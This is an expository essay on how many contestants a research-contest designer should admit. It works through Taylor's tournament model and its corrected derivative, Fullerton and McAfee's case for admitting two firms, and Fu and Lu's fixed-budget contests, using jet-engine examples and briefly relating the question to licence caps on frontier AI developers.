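# How many contestants should a contest designer admit? Research tournaments, restricted entry and caps on frontier AI developers

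## What a research contest is and what its designer can choose

A research contest is a way of buying an innovation. A sponsor, usually a firm or a government agency, announces a prize. Several contestants do research at their own expense, and the one with the best result wins the prize while the others get nothing. *Prizes and Lemons* (Ding and Wolfstetter, 2009) gives the example of Napoleon, who in 1795 offered 12,000 francs for a method of preserving food, which led to canning. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway chose its locomotive in 1829 through the Rainhill Trials, which George and Robert Stephenson won with the Rocket. Research contests are still in use, and *Procuring New Ideas* (Bossard, Möller and Roux, 2026) puts the US Department of Defense's spending on them, under a single programme for small businesses, at more than $1 billion a year.

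The designer of a contest sets its rules, including how many contestants to admit. Economists have disagreed about the right number for three decades. The dispute now matters for AI policy because a licence cap, a legal limit on how many companies may develop frontier AI (the most capable systems), would restrict the number of competitors much as a contest designer does. However, the government imposing the cap might pay no prize and might not want the fastest possible research.

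### Why a buyer would run a contest

Suppose a defence ministry wants a better jet engine. It could sign a contract with one firm and pay for the firm's effort, meaning what it spends on research. But the ministry cannot see most of that effort. Even if it counts the engineers in the building, it cannot easily tell whether they are working on the promising idea or billing for routine work. Inspectors help, but oversight is expensive. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, cite a Carnegie Commission estimate that regulatory oversight cost the US Department of Defense about 40 percent of its acquisition budget.

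The ministry could instead pay according to quality, with a large sum for an excellent engine and a small one for a mediocre engine. But once the engine is delivered, the ministry has a reason to call an excellent engine mediocre, the firm has a reason to call a mediocre engine excellent, and a judge who knows nothing about engines has to decide between them. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025), in *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers*, state the usual assumption that the buyer can observe quality but no court can verify it, so no contract can make payment depend on it. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, which started the modern literature on research tournaments, offers them as the remedy for both hidden effort and unprovable quality.

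A prize avoids both problems. If the ministry promises €30 million to the firm with the best engine, a court can enforce the promise without judging any engine, because it only has to check that the ministry paid one of the contestants. The ministry owes the same sum whoever wins, so it saves nothing by understating the quality of the best entry, and it would rather own the better engine. The firms can foresee this, so they have a reason to do the research even if nobody monitors them.

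This depends on two conditions that sometimes fail. First, the judges must want the best entry to win. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and the astronomers who dominated the prize committee tried to keep the money from John Harrison, a clockmaker. Second, the innovation should be worth little outside the contest. Ding and Wolfstetter give the example of John Wesley Hyatt, who invented celluloid while trying to win $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. He patented it instead of entering, because he could also license it for film and dental plates. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, therefore consider only innovators who cannot profit by marketing the innovation themselves. This condition holds fairly well for a fighter engine with one possible buyer.

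### What the designer can set

The designer's first choice is the prize, which need not be cash. Lockheed won the US Air Force's 1991 fly-off for a new fighter with the F-22, and its reward was a production contract then expected to exceed $90 billion. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the firm that wins the American development contract for an aircraft, ship or tactical missile typically gets the production contracts too, without further competition. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) finds that the best scheme relies mainly on follow-on contracts and supplements them with cash. A designer can also split the prize among several contestants, or let them name the price they want for their own innovations.

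An entry fee is what a contestant pays the designer for the right to compete. It offsets part of the cost of the prize. The fee can also be negative. For example, a ministry may subsidise firms that could not otherwise afford to take part.

The designer also chooses how many contestants to admit and how to select them. The ministry might admit everyone who applies, or set an entry fee that only a few will pay. It might auction the places, hoping that the firms with the best prospects will bid the most. Or it might draw up a shortlist of the applicants with the best records. A shortlist requires the designer to know who is able before the contest begins, which is more plausible for engine makers with a long history than for unknown inventors.

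Designers also decide how long the contest lasts and what contestants learn about each other during it. In the two-stage model of Bossard and colleagues, telling contestants exactly how their rival is doing raises total investment when the prize is small relative to costs and lowers it when the prize is large.

### Equilibrium and rent

Suppose two equally able firms can each spend €10 million to develop one engine design, with luck deciding how good the design turns out. The better design wins a prize of €30 million. If both firms take part, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects €15 million in winnings and a profit of €5 million after costs. A firm that stayed out would get nothing, so neither firm can do better by changing its own plan while the other's stays the same. A set of strategies with this property is called an equilibrium.

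Each firm's rent is the €5 million by which its expected winnings exceed its expected costs. The ministry did not have to spend this money. It could cut the prize to €20 million, and both firms would still be willing to enter, expecting only to break even. Ding and Wolfstetter calculate the same prize, twice the cost of a design, for two firms of this kind. The ministry could instead keep the prize at €30 million and charge each firm a €5 million entry fee, which would leave everyone in the same position as the smaller prize.

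If the ministry cuts the prize further, to €15 million, two firms that both develop a design lose €2.5 million each on average, so entry by both is no longer an equilibrium. If the firms cannot agree on which should stay out, each enters with probability two thirds, and there is a one in nine chance that neither enters and the ministry gets no engine. Adding a third firm causes a similar problem. With a prize of €20 million, three entrants would each expect to win about €6.7 million, well short of their costs, so a designer who wants more entrants has to spend more, on the prize or in some other way.

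Real contestants choose how much research to do as well as whether to enter. In Taylor's model, a firm pays for one attempt after another until it has an innovation that meets its acceptance threshold, the quality at which it stops. Working out the equilibrium threshold is hard, so people may not behave as the theory predicts. Fullerton and colleagues tested this on 103 students, who paid for random numbers between 0 and 999 and won a prize if they held the highest number in their group. Individuals strayed from the predicted threshold in both directions, but average effort and winning numbers were close to equilibrium. The exception was the contest that combined many competitors with a long time to search. In long contests with several competitors, the heaviest spenders had time to more than make up for the lightest, and total research was sometimes excessive. This is some reason to trust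 equilibrium predictions more for small, short contests than for large, long ones, though students drawing numbers are very different from engine makers.

### Tournaments and races

In a research tournament, the designer fixes the end date but not the quality of the winning entry. In a race, the designer fixes the quality, and the first contestant to reach it wins, whenever that happens. The ministry runs a tournament if it promises to buy the best engine on the test stand on 1 June, and a race if it promises to buy the first engine that produces a given thrust on a given amount of fuel. Netflix also fixed the quality in 2006, when it offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations.

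Success in a tournament depends on how good the winner is, while success in a race depends on how soon somebody wins, or whether anybody does. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) study a designer who wants to maximize the chance that somebody achieves an innovation that may turn out to be impossible. A contestant who hears that nobody has succeeded grows pessimistic and may give up. They show that the designer can sometimes do better by keeping results secret and dividing the prize equally among all who succeed by the deadline, even though winner-take-all seems to give a stronger incentive.

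Protopappas and Rietzke cite a 2003 result by Baye and Hoppe that some patent races are strategically equivalent to tournaments. Others are not, and most of the advice about how many contestants to admit comes from models of tournaments.

### What the designer wants

A sponsor buying one engine design cares about the best output, meaning the quality of the best innovation that anyone submits. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, contrast a research department, which would rather have one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones than 101 good ones, with a sales manager, who would rather have 101 good salespeople. The sales manager cares about the sum of what everyone contributes. The equivalent in a research contest is total effort, the combined effort of all contestants, which might matter to a ministry that wants to keep several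 engine makers in practice.

Most sponsors also have a budget, so a more realistic goal is often to maximize the value of the best output minus the prize. Fullerton and colleagues use the similar goal of obtaining research of a given quality at the lowest possible cost.

The best number of contestants for the same contest can depend on which of these goals the designer has. Suppose, as before, that firms spend €10 million on one design each, and that a design is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to €100 million to the ministry. The ministry sets the prize just high enough for every firm to break even, so the prize equals total effort.

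| Firms admitted | Prize, equal to total effort (€ million) | Expected value of the best engine (€ million) | Best engine minus prize (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 67 | 47 |
| 3 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

A ministry that cares only about getting the best engine should keep adding firms if someone else pays the prize, and so should one that wants the most total effort. A ministry that subtracts the prize from the value of the best engine should stop at two firms. The best number depends on how much the designs could be worth. If they could be worth up to €150 million, three firms would be better than either two or four.

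The best number of contestants also depends on the designer's goal in models where contestants choose how hard to work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, study a contest whose designer shortlists the ablest applicants and announces the cut-off score. A shortlist of exactly two maximizes the highest individual performance, but the length of the shortlist has no effect on total performance.

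### Two forces and two positions

The table assumes that every firm produces one design at a fixed cost. If firms can choose how much to spend, a larger field can change how much research each one does. A firm's chance of winning the prize falls from one in two to one in ten when the field grows from two equal firms to ten. Extra research then has a smaller expected payoff, and a firm may reasonably do less of it. But each additional contestant also makes another attempt at the problem, and the sponsor needs only one attempt to succeed.

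Both forces show up in data. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 software contests and found that added competitors lowered results across the board but made it likelier that at least one contestant would find an exceptional solution. The two effects were of comparable size, and which was larger depended on how uncertain the problem was. The first effect does not always hold in theory. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) shows that when contestants still earn rent, an extra rival can make each of them hold out for a better result.

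Economists who give more weight to the first force recommend a small field. Taylor argued against free entry because each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants rises. Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee in 1999, and Che and Gale in 2003, went further and often recommended admitting just two firms. Others favor open entry. Terwiesch and Xu accept that contestants in a crowd work less hard, but argue that the sponsor can still benefit because a crowd produces more varied solutions. Sponsors have often acted on the second view. In 1418, Florence invited anyone to propose a dome for its cathedral and picked the design of a goldsmith, Filippo Brunelleschi. Netflix received submissions from 5,169 individuals and teams for its contest.

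## Taylor's case for a small field, and its correction

Taylor objected to open entry because he believed that each firm does less research when it faces more rivals. This is true in a contest without a deadline, but Ozdenoren and Erkurt showed in 2026 that it can be false in a short contest with cheap attempts. Taylor and two co-authors showed the same thing that year. The original paper had left a term out of a derivative. Most of Taylor's model still holds after the correction, and his advice to limit entry probably does too, though it needs a different justification.

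### How the tournament works

In Taylor's model, N identical firms compete for a prize W over a fixed number of periods. In each period a firm can pay c to develop one design. Economists call this a draw, because the quality of the design is random. The quality of every design comes from the same distribution, and a firm learns nothing from a failure that would improve its next attempt. Firms cannot see each other's results. At the end, each firm submits its best design, and the best submission wins the prize.

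In *Rank-order innovation tournaments*, Keller restates Taylor's model in two stages. Each firm decides whether to take part in the entry stage, then decides each period whether to invest again in the contest stage. Taylor proved that the game has only one equilibrium, in which every firm uses the same acceptance threshold from the first period to the last.

A firm's standard for a good enough design stays the same as the deadline approaches. A firm that develops another design keeps the one it has, so it only has to decide whether the likely improvement is worth c. The better its best design already is, the smaller the likely improvement. If another attempt isn't worth the money today, it won't be worth it next month, when the firm has the same design.

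Suppose the defence ministry offers €20 million for the best engine and each design costs a firm €1 million, rather than the €10 million assumed earlier, so c is 5 percent of W. As before, a design is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to €100 million to the ministry.

### Search without a deadline

The equilibrium is simplest if firms can keep developing designs for as long as they like, a case that Taylor mentioned in a footnote and Ozdenoren and Erkurt worked out. Every firm then eventually submits a design above the threshold. A firm that stopped with a design exactly at the threshold would certainly lose, so stopping there is worth nothing. A firm at the threshold is indifferent between stopping and continuing, so continuing must be worth nothing too.

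This is enough to find the threshold. Let p be the probability that a design meets it. A design that does so has the same chance of being the best as each rival's submission, which is 1/N. One more draw therefore brings in pW/N on average and costs c. For the two to be equal,

p = Nc/W.

With two firms, p is 10 percent, and each firm develops ten designs on average before it stops. With four firms, p is 20 percent, and each develops five. In both cases the firms together develop 20 designs and spend €20 million, which equals the prize. Competition has eliminated their rent, so no firm would pay a fee to enter.

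The ministry gets slightly less for the same money when it admits four firms instead of two. With two firms, each keeps working until it has a design worth at least €90 million, and the better submission is worth €96.7 million on average. With four, each stops at €80 million or more, and the best submission is worth €96 million on average. The chance that the winning engine is worth less than €95 million rises from 25 percent to about 32 percent.

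Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that this holds for every distribution of quality. They start with N + 1 firms, remove one, and make the others more selective until total spending returns to its original level. The smaller group is then less likely to fall short of any given quality. The proof relies on the fact that an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean. Two firms are therefore best for a sponsor who can also choose the prize. In the engine example, though, the ministry loses only €0.7 million by admitting four.

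The firms' behaviour depends only on N, c and W. How much better the best designs are than the average doesn't affect it, because a firm wins by having the best design, whatever the margin. The sponsor does need to know the size of that gap when it sets the prize. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that the right prize stays the same if the value of every design rises by the same amount, but increases if exceptional designs become more valuable.

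Without a deadline, the sponsor also gains nothing by concentrating the money on first place. If four firms compete, the ministry could pay €10 million, €6 million and €4 million to the top three and get the same research as if it paid the whole sum to the winner. A design above the threshold is equally likely to finish in any position, so a firm cares only about the average prize and what last place pays. But paying something for last place weakens the incentive, since a firm can collect that much without trying to beat anyone.

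### A deadline and two attempts each

Now suppose the ministry allows time for only two designs per firm. Let a be the share of designs that fall below the threshold. If a = 0.76, a firm stops after its first design only if that design is in the top 24 percent. With two firms, the rival misses the threshold on both attempts with probability a², which is also the chance of winning for a firm that stops with a first design exactly at the threshold.

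If this firm develops a second design, there are two possibilities. With probability a the second design is worse, in which case the firm submits the first and its chance of winning hasn't changed. With probability 1 − a the second is better, and the chance of winning is then somewhere between a² and 1, with an average of (1 + a²)/2. Subtracting a² and multiplying by 1 − a gives the value of the second design as a share of the prize. At the threshold, this has to equal its cost:

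c/W = (1 − a)(1 − a²)/2.

With c at 5 percent of W, a is about 0.76. Each firm stops if its first design is worth €76 million or more, and otherwise develops a second. On average it develops 1.76 designs at a cost of €1.76 million and wins €10 million, so its expected rent is about €8.2 million.

The deadline preserves this rent. Firms would compete it away by developing more designs if they had time. Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace the rent to cases where a firm wins without a rival having reached the threshold. Either the winner alone reached it, or nobody did and the best of the rejected designs won. In all other cases, a firm's expected prize money exactly covers its research costs. With more attempts, wins without a rival at the threshold become rarer, and the rent shrinks toward zero.

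### Why the sponsor charges a fee and aims low

An entry fee lets the sponsor recover the rent without weakening the incentive to do research. A firm that has paid the fee can't get it back, so the fee doesn't affect when the firm stops. In the example, the ministry could charge each firm €8.2 million. It would still pay the winner €20 million, but its net cost would be about €3.5 million, which is what the two firms together spend on research.

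If the ministry couldn't charge fees, it would have to cut the prize, and firms would respond by searching less. With two firms, its best prize would be a little under €5 million, leaving it about €72 million after paying the winner. With the larger prize and the fees, it keeps about €76 million. But each firm then needs €8.2 million in hand to compete in a contest that requires at most €2 million of research. A new engine maker might be unable to raise that much, even if an established one could do so easily.

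Because fees recover the rent, the sponsor can choose the prize for its effect on research, and so needs to know how selective the firms should be. A ministry that ran its own laboratory, saw each design as it arrived and had no deadline should continue until it had a design worth about €86 million, because beyond that point the average improvement from another design is worth less than the €1 million it costs. Economists call this threshold the first-best level.

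Firms in a tournament may run out of time before any of them reaches this level, or they may overshoot it and spend more on the engine than the extra quality is worth. According to Taylor, the best tournament balances these two risks. Ozdenoren and Erkurt report that he advises designers to "aim short", which means setting the terms of the contest so that firms stop at a quality below the first-best. They describe this as protection against the risk that firms fall short.

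Another reason to aim low is that firms can't see each other's designs. Suppose one firm has an engine worth €80 million and is considering another attempt. If a rival already has one worth €95 million, most improvements would be useless to the ministry, but the firm doesn't know that. The attempt's expected benefit to the ministry is therefore smaller than it would be in a single laboratory. Each firm should stop sooner when more firms are searching this way. With two attempts each, the ministry in the example should aim for a threshold of about €84 million if it admits two firms and about €71 million if it admits five.

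Taylor combined the fee with a limit on the number of contestants. As Fullerton and colleagues summarize the result, a sponsor that does both can obtain an efficient amount of research without supervising anyone.

### The missing term

To see where Taylor's argument about effort goes wrong, consider what happens when a third firm joins the two that had two attempts each. A firm that stops at the threshold now wins only if both rivals miss it twice, which has probability a⁴. The equation for the threshold becomes

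c/W = (1 − a)(1 − a²)(1 + 2a²)/3.

With c at 5 percent of W, a rises from about 0.76 to about 0.81. Each firm now rejects a first design worth €78 million that it would have accepted with one rival.

This happens because adding a third firm reduces a mediocre design's chance of winning more than a good one's. If the firms keep their old threshold of €76 million, the chance of winning for a firm that stops exactly there falls from 58 percent to 34 percent. For a firm that gets a better design on its second attempt, the chance falls only from 79 percent to 64 percent on average. The advantage of being above the threshold rather than at it therefore grows from 21 percentage points to 30. This raises the value of a second attempt from €1 million, exactly what it costs, to about €1.4 million, so a firm with a €76 million design should try again.

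If designs cost €5 million each, so that c is 25 percent of W, the result is the opposite. With two firms, the threshold is about €40 million. A firm that stops there wins only 16 percent of the time, since its rival will probably do better, so adding a third firm can't lower that chance much. It does more to lower the chance of a firm with a better design, which falls from 58 percent to 40 percent. A second attempt is then worth about €4.4 million, less than it costs, and the threshold falls to about €30 million.

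The two curves cross where a is one half and the cost c is 18.75 percent of the prize W. With a prize of €20 million, adding a third firm makes the other two more selective if a design costs less than €3.75 million, and less selective if it costs more.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt derive a condition for any field size and any number of attempts k. Let A be the probability that a firm misses the threshold with all of its attempts, which is aᵏ, and let V be the rent of each firm. If N could vary continuously, the threshold would rise with N exactly when

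V × ln(1/A) > (W/N²)(1 − Aᴺ).

The right-hand side reflects the smaller share of the prize that each firm can expect when more firms divide it. The left-hand side arises because a new rival makes stopping at the threshold riskier, and a firm with more rent to lose has a stronger reason to respond by searching further. Taylor's derivation, in equation A5 of his technical appendix, included the first effect but omitted the second. He had in effect held fixed the chance of beating all the rivals while their number grew. Without a deadline, the omission would not have mattered, because V would be zero and only the right-hand side would remain.

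Let A be each firm's chance of never reaching the threshold in a two-firm contest. The equilibrium equation implies that adding a third firm raises the threshold if A is more than one quarter. If each attempt costs 5 percent of the prize, this happens in contests that allow up to nine attempts per firm. With ten or more, a third firm lowers the threshold, as Taylor said. His claim therefore holds even in finite contests, provided they are long enough that firms usually reach the threshold.

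Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor reached the same correction independently in *The neglected encouragement effect in small-scale research tournaments* (June 2026). According to Ozdenoren and Erkurt, their model differs because firms search continuously and innovations arrive at random moments, but its equilibrium is the limit of the earlier model's as attempts become very frequent and very cheap. They also find that the field size at which firms are most selective shrinks as the contest gets longer, and that in long contests every additional rival discourages search. The agreement matters more than usual because Taylor made the original claim.

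The encouragement also occurs when firms can't go back to designs they rejected. Ozdenoren and Erkurt study such contests too, as when companies compete to hire the best chief engineer and a rejected candidate takes another job. If each company can interview two candidates at no cost and there are two companies, each hires its first candidate if that person is in the top 38 percent. With three companies, the first candidate has to be in the top 31 percent.

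### What remains of the case against free entry

If the field keeps growing, adding firms always discourages the contestants eventually. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that the threshold rises to a single peak and then falls, although in some contests it falls from the start. The table uses the engine example, with a prize of €20 million, a cost of €1 million per design and two attempts per firm.

| Firms | Acceptance threshold (€ million) | Designs per firm | Rent per firm before fees (€ million) | Best engine (€ million) | Total research spending (€ million) | Best engine minus spending (€ million) |
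|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 1.76 | 8.2 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| 3 | 81 | 1.81 | 4.9 | 85 | 5 | 80 |
| 5 | 84 | 1.84 | 2.2 | 91 | 9 | 82 |
| 10 | 81 | 1.81 | 0.2 | 95 | 18 | 77 |
| 15 | 33 | 1.33 | 0.0 | 95 | 20 | 75 |

The threshold peaks at six firms, then declines slowly until the rents are gone, when it collapses. By the time there are 15 firms, they are together spending the whole prize and have no reason to be selective.

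Free entry still looks like a mistake. A ministry that recovers the rents through fees keeps the amount in the last column, and it does best with five firms, even if it adjusts the prize for each field size. If it charged nothing and admitted every firm that expected at least to break even, about 20 would enter and develop one design each, leaving the ministry with about €75 million. Doubling the field from five to ten raises the best engine's value by about €4 million but adds about €9 million to research spending. That is a good reason to limit entry, even though ten firms are about as selective as three.

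So Taylor's conclusion holds in this example, but his explanation doesn't. The waste comes from duplicated research and would occur even if every firm worked as hard as before. Ozdenoren and Erkurt similarly conclude that free entry would lead to too much parallel search in contests without a deadline.

The example also suggests that effort per firm is a poor guide to whether a sponsor should admit another firm. When designs cost €1 million, a third firm raises the expected value of the best engine by almost €6 million. Only about €0.2 million of that comes from the firms' greater selectivity, and the rest comes from the additional firm itself. When designs cost €5 million, a third firm makes each firm less selective, but the expected value of the best engine still rises from about €76 million to €81 million. Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor similarly separate the direct effect of another participant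 from an "encouragement premium". They use this distinction to study when a sponsor should subsidise entry, whereas in 1995 Taylor recommended an entry fee.

The rest of the 1995 paper holds up better. Ozdenoren and Erkurt rely on Taylor's proof that the equilibrium is unique, and they accept his account of how fees transfer the rent to the sponsor. The faulty derivative doesn't affect the advice to aim below the first-best level, because that advice concerns how selective the firms should be, whatever their number. The paper's claim about effort is still correct for long contests, for expensive research and for fields that are already large.

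In the model, the best number of firms is two when there is no deadline. With a deadline, the best number depends on the costs and on how quality varies, and it rises when a few designs are worth far more than the rest. The model therefore can't support a general rule that a small field means two firms.

### The model in the laboratory

All of this assumes that firms can find the equilibrium threshold. In *An Experimental Investigation of Research Tournaments*, the journal version of their study of 103 students, Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999) describe the obvious alternative, that people follow a rule of thumb such as always taking the same number of draws.

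Fullerton and colleagues recruited the students from undergraduate social science classes at the University of New Mexico. The students couldn't see each other's computer screens. Each received enough laboratory money to pay for a draw in every period, and kept whatever they didn't spend. Each draw produced a random number, with every value equally likely. The students knew what a draw cost, how many they could take and how many competitors they faced. After each round they moved to a new group, without knowing how many rounds there would be.

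The experiment had five treatments, which differed in the number of competitors, the maximum number of draws and the size of the prize. Each student took part in only one session, so the experimenters could compare treatments without worrying that students had learned their strategy in an earlier session.

Most students appeared to use a stopping rule. The experimenters calculated the threshold that would have produced the average number of draws in each treatment, and in four of the five treatments it was close to the prediction. In every comparison between two treatments, the average winning number and research spending as a share of the prize both differed in the direction the theory predicted. This is fairly strong support for the model, because the theory predicted more research relative to the prize for some pairs of treatments and less for others. Students who took a fixed number of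 draws would have been unlikely to match both kinds of prediction.

In all but one treatment, the students took slightly fewer draws than they should have. Contests with only two periods tended to produce too little research in total, because the keenest students ran out of time before they could make up for those who did very little. Long, crowded contests sometimes produced too much, and Fullerton and colleagues warn that a real sponsor who allows too many competitors too much time could drive some of them into bankruptcy. They expect firms to eventually learn to spend less or leave the market, but a sponsor that needs those firms for its next contest may not want to wait for that.

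The 2026 correction doesn't undermine these results, because the predictions came from Taylor's equilibrium thresholds, which were right, and not from his claim about how they change with the number of firms. But the experiment doesn't settle whether a new rival encourages people to search more in practice. With two attempts and cheap draws, a third contestant should in theory add about 0.05 draws per person. An effect of that size would be hard to detect because the students varied so much in how long they kept searching, even though the experimenters had given every member of a group the same costs and odds. Real firms differ in both, which gives a sponsor a reason to care about who enters as well as how many.

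## Fullerton and McAfee's case for admitting the best two

Taylor's firms are identical, so his sponsor only has to decide how many to admit. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, consider firms with different research costs. They conclude that a sponsor who charges for entry should generally admit only the two firms with the lowest costs, and they propose an unusual auction to find them. The proofs are in their technical appendix (1996), which corresponds to a slightly earlier version of the paper. Giebe (2010), in *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction*, attributes the same two results to the published version.

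### A lottery with designs as tickets

In Fullerton and McAfee's model, each firm decides at the start how much research to do, whereas Taylor's firms stop once they have a good enough design. Suppose the defence ministry's contestants develop 20 engine designs between them, and one firm develops five of these. Each design is equally likely to be the best, so that firm wins with probability 5/20. This is a lottery-form contest, because a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if each design were a lottery ticket. Fullerton and McAfee measure a firm's effort by the amount of research it does, not its spending, because a euro buys more research at some firms than at others.

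Fullerton and McAfee assume that the quality of the best engine depends only on how many designs the firms develop in total. Twenty designs from two firms are as good as one each from 20 firms, so a ministry that wants the best engine wants more total effort. This assumption is strong because it rules out another firm approaching the problem differently, and it means that a firm's tenth design costs no more than its first.

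Each firm pays a fixed cost g to take part, and then c for each design. If the prize is P, the firm's own effort is z and total effort is Z, its expected profit is

Pz/Z − cz − g.

A little more effort raises the firm's chance of winning at the rate (Z − z)/Z². The firm keeps adding effort until the extra prize money it can expect equals the extra cost:

P(Z − z)/Z² = c.

Each of the m firms in the contest has an equation like this, with its own z and c. Adding up the left-hand sides gives P(mZ − Z)/Z², or P(m − 1)/Z. The right-hand sides add up to the sum of the firms' costs per design, which can be called C. Therefore

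Z = P(m − 1)/C.

If all the firms have the same cost c, the total number of designs becomes P(m − 1)/(mc). With a prize of €20 million and a cost of €1 million per design, two firms develop five designs each, ten in total. Four firms develop 3.75 each, 15 in total, and ten firms develop 1.8 each, 18 in total. (A fraction of a design can stand for a less thorough attempt.) Each firm does less research in a larger field, as Taylor thought, but the sponsor gets more research in total for the same prize.

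If costs differ, a firm's share of total effort is 1 − c(m − 1)/C, and its rent before any fee is P times the square of this share, minus g. A firm with very high costs does no research. With three firms, the one with the highest cost does none if its cost exceeds the sum of the other two firms' costs. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) extends this rule to contestants who also value the prize differently. Fullerton and McAfee prove that each set of entrants has only one equilibrium, and that the firms that do research in it are those with the lowest costs.

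### Why two firms cost less than three

In Fullerton and McAfee's model, the sponsor wants a fixed amount of research for as little money as possible. It charges every entrant the same fee, set so that the weakest one just breaks even.

Suppose the ministry wants ten designs from equally able firms. Each design costs €1 million, and taking part costs each firm another €0.5 million.

| Firms | Prize needed (€ million) | Entry fee per firm (€ million) | Prize minus fees (€ million) |
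|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 0.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 |

Since the fees take all the rent, the last column equals what the firms spend, Zc + mg. The designs cost €10 million whoever develops them, so each extra firm adds €0.5 million. The ministry can't go below two firms, because a lone firm would win the prize without doing any research. If taking part cost nothing, the ministry would pay the same for any field of two or more.

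Without fees, the ministry pays the whole prize and does best by admitting five firms. A sixth would lose money by joining. But a ministry that can charge fees does better by admitting two, because it pays €11 million instead of €12.5 million.

Unequal costs give the sponsor another reason to admit only two firms. Suppose the ministry wants one unit of research, which would cost the three best firms €1 million, €1.2 million and €1.4 million if each did it alone. There are no fixed costs, and the figures are rounded.

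| | Best two firms | All three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Prize needed (€ million) | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| Entry fee per firm (€ million) | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Research spending (€ million) | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Rent left to the firms after fees (€ million) | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Prize minus fees (€ million) | 1.29 | 1.53 |

Adding the third firm makes the research slightly more expensive, because a less efficient firm now does some of it. It has a larger effect on the entry fee. The third firm would pay at most €0.09 million to enter, so the ministry can't charge the two better firms more than that either. Those two firms therefore keep rent that the ministry could have collected by leaving the third firm out.

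Again, the answer is different without fees. Three firms need a prize of €1.8 million and two need €2.2 million, so the larger field is cheaper. This is true whenever there are no fixed costs, because the formula for Z implies that any firm willing to do some research reduces the prize the sponsor must offer. The case for two firms therefore depends on the sponsor being able to collect fees, as well as on the firms' costs. Fees also help designers who want revenue for its own sake. *Contests with entry fees* (Duffy, Matros and Valencia, 2023) shows that they raise a designer's expected revenue with any number of bidders.

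### The condition on costs

Fullerton and McAfee prove the result on two for some patterns of cost but not for all. Rank the firms from cheapest to most expensive and calculate

m × (cost of the mth firm)/(sum of the first m firms' costs).

This ratio is the weakest entrant's cost divided by the average entrant's cost. If it never falls as more firms are admitted, admitting two is cheapest. In the example, it rises from 1.09 with two firms to 1.17 with three. It also rises whenever costs increase by equal amounts or equal percentages from each firm to the next.

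The ratio can fall when one firm is far ahead of several similar rivals. With costs of €1 million, €2 million and €2 million, admitting the third firm lowers it from 1.33 to 1.2, and the ministry spends €2.2 million after fees, compared with about €2.33 million for two firms. If only one rival enters, the leader can win two thirds of the time without working very hard, and it keeps €1 million of rent after paying the same modest fee as its rival. A second rival cuts that rent to €0.8 million and raises research spending by less than €0.07 million, so the ministry gains if the fixed cost of another entrant is below about €0.13 million.

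This exception exists because all the firms pay the same fee. If the ministry could charge the leader more, it would collect the rent directly and have no reason to admit the second rival. Adding a firm with higher costs than those already in the contest always makes the research more expensive, because the new firm takes over some of the others' work. A sponsor who knew every firm's costs and could set individual fees would therefore always choose two. This requires a lot of information, and a ministry might also find it hard to justify charging one company several times as much as its competitor.

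### A fixed budget leads to the same number

Fu and Lu (2006), in *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry*, study the opposite problem, in which an organizer with a fixed budget wants to maximize total effort, measured in money. The contestants are identical, and each must pay a fixed cost to enter. The organizer can spend the budget on the prize or on entry subsidies, or it can charge entry fees and add the proceeds to the prize.

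The best contest leaves the contestants no rent, because the organizer could use any rent to enlarge the prize. The budget then covers only effort and entry costs, so with m contestants and an entry cost of g each, total effort equals the budget minus mg. Each additional contestant reduces total effort by g, so the best number is two. Fu and Lu's proof doesn't depend on precisely how effort affects the chance of winning, as long as there are no increasing returns to effort. The same contest also gets the most effort from each contestant.

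In a lottery-form contest with two contestants, the organizer should charge for entry if the entry cost, g, is below a quarter of its budget and subsidise entry if g is between a quarter and a half. Above a half, it can't attract two contestants. With a budget of €20 million and an entry cost of €1 million, the organizer charges each contestant €8 million and offers a prize of €36 million, and the contestants spend a total of €18 million on research. If the entry cost is €8 million, the organizer has to pay each contestant €6 million to take part, which leaves a prize of only €8 million, and total research spending falls to €4 million.

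Fu and Lu use this to explain why the US Department of Defense subsidises research by competing contractors. A military project may require equipment and knowledge that have no other use, so few firms would enter without a subsidy. A firm developing a civilian product can often reuse what it buys, which lowers its true entry cost and makes a fee more suitable. Fu and Lu find that when there is no entry cost, total effort is the same for any number of contestants, provided there are two or more and the organizer charges the right fee.

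### What another firm might add

Both arguments for two firms depend on a unit of effort being equally useful whichever firm supplies it. This doesn't hold for a sponsor who wants the best output if each firm's research has diminishing returns. Suppose a firm needs €1 million to develop one design, €4 million for two and €9 million for three. In Fu and Lu's contest with a €20 million budget and an entry cost of €1 million, two firms spend €9 million each and develop six designs in total. If the sponsor sets the prize and fees to attract ten firms, they spend €1 million each and develop ten designs. Total effort falls from €18 million to €10 million, in line with Fu and Lu's formula. Fu and Lu are right that two firms maximize research spending, but a sponsor buying an engine should prefer having ten designs to choose from.

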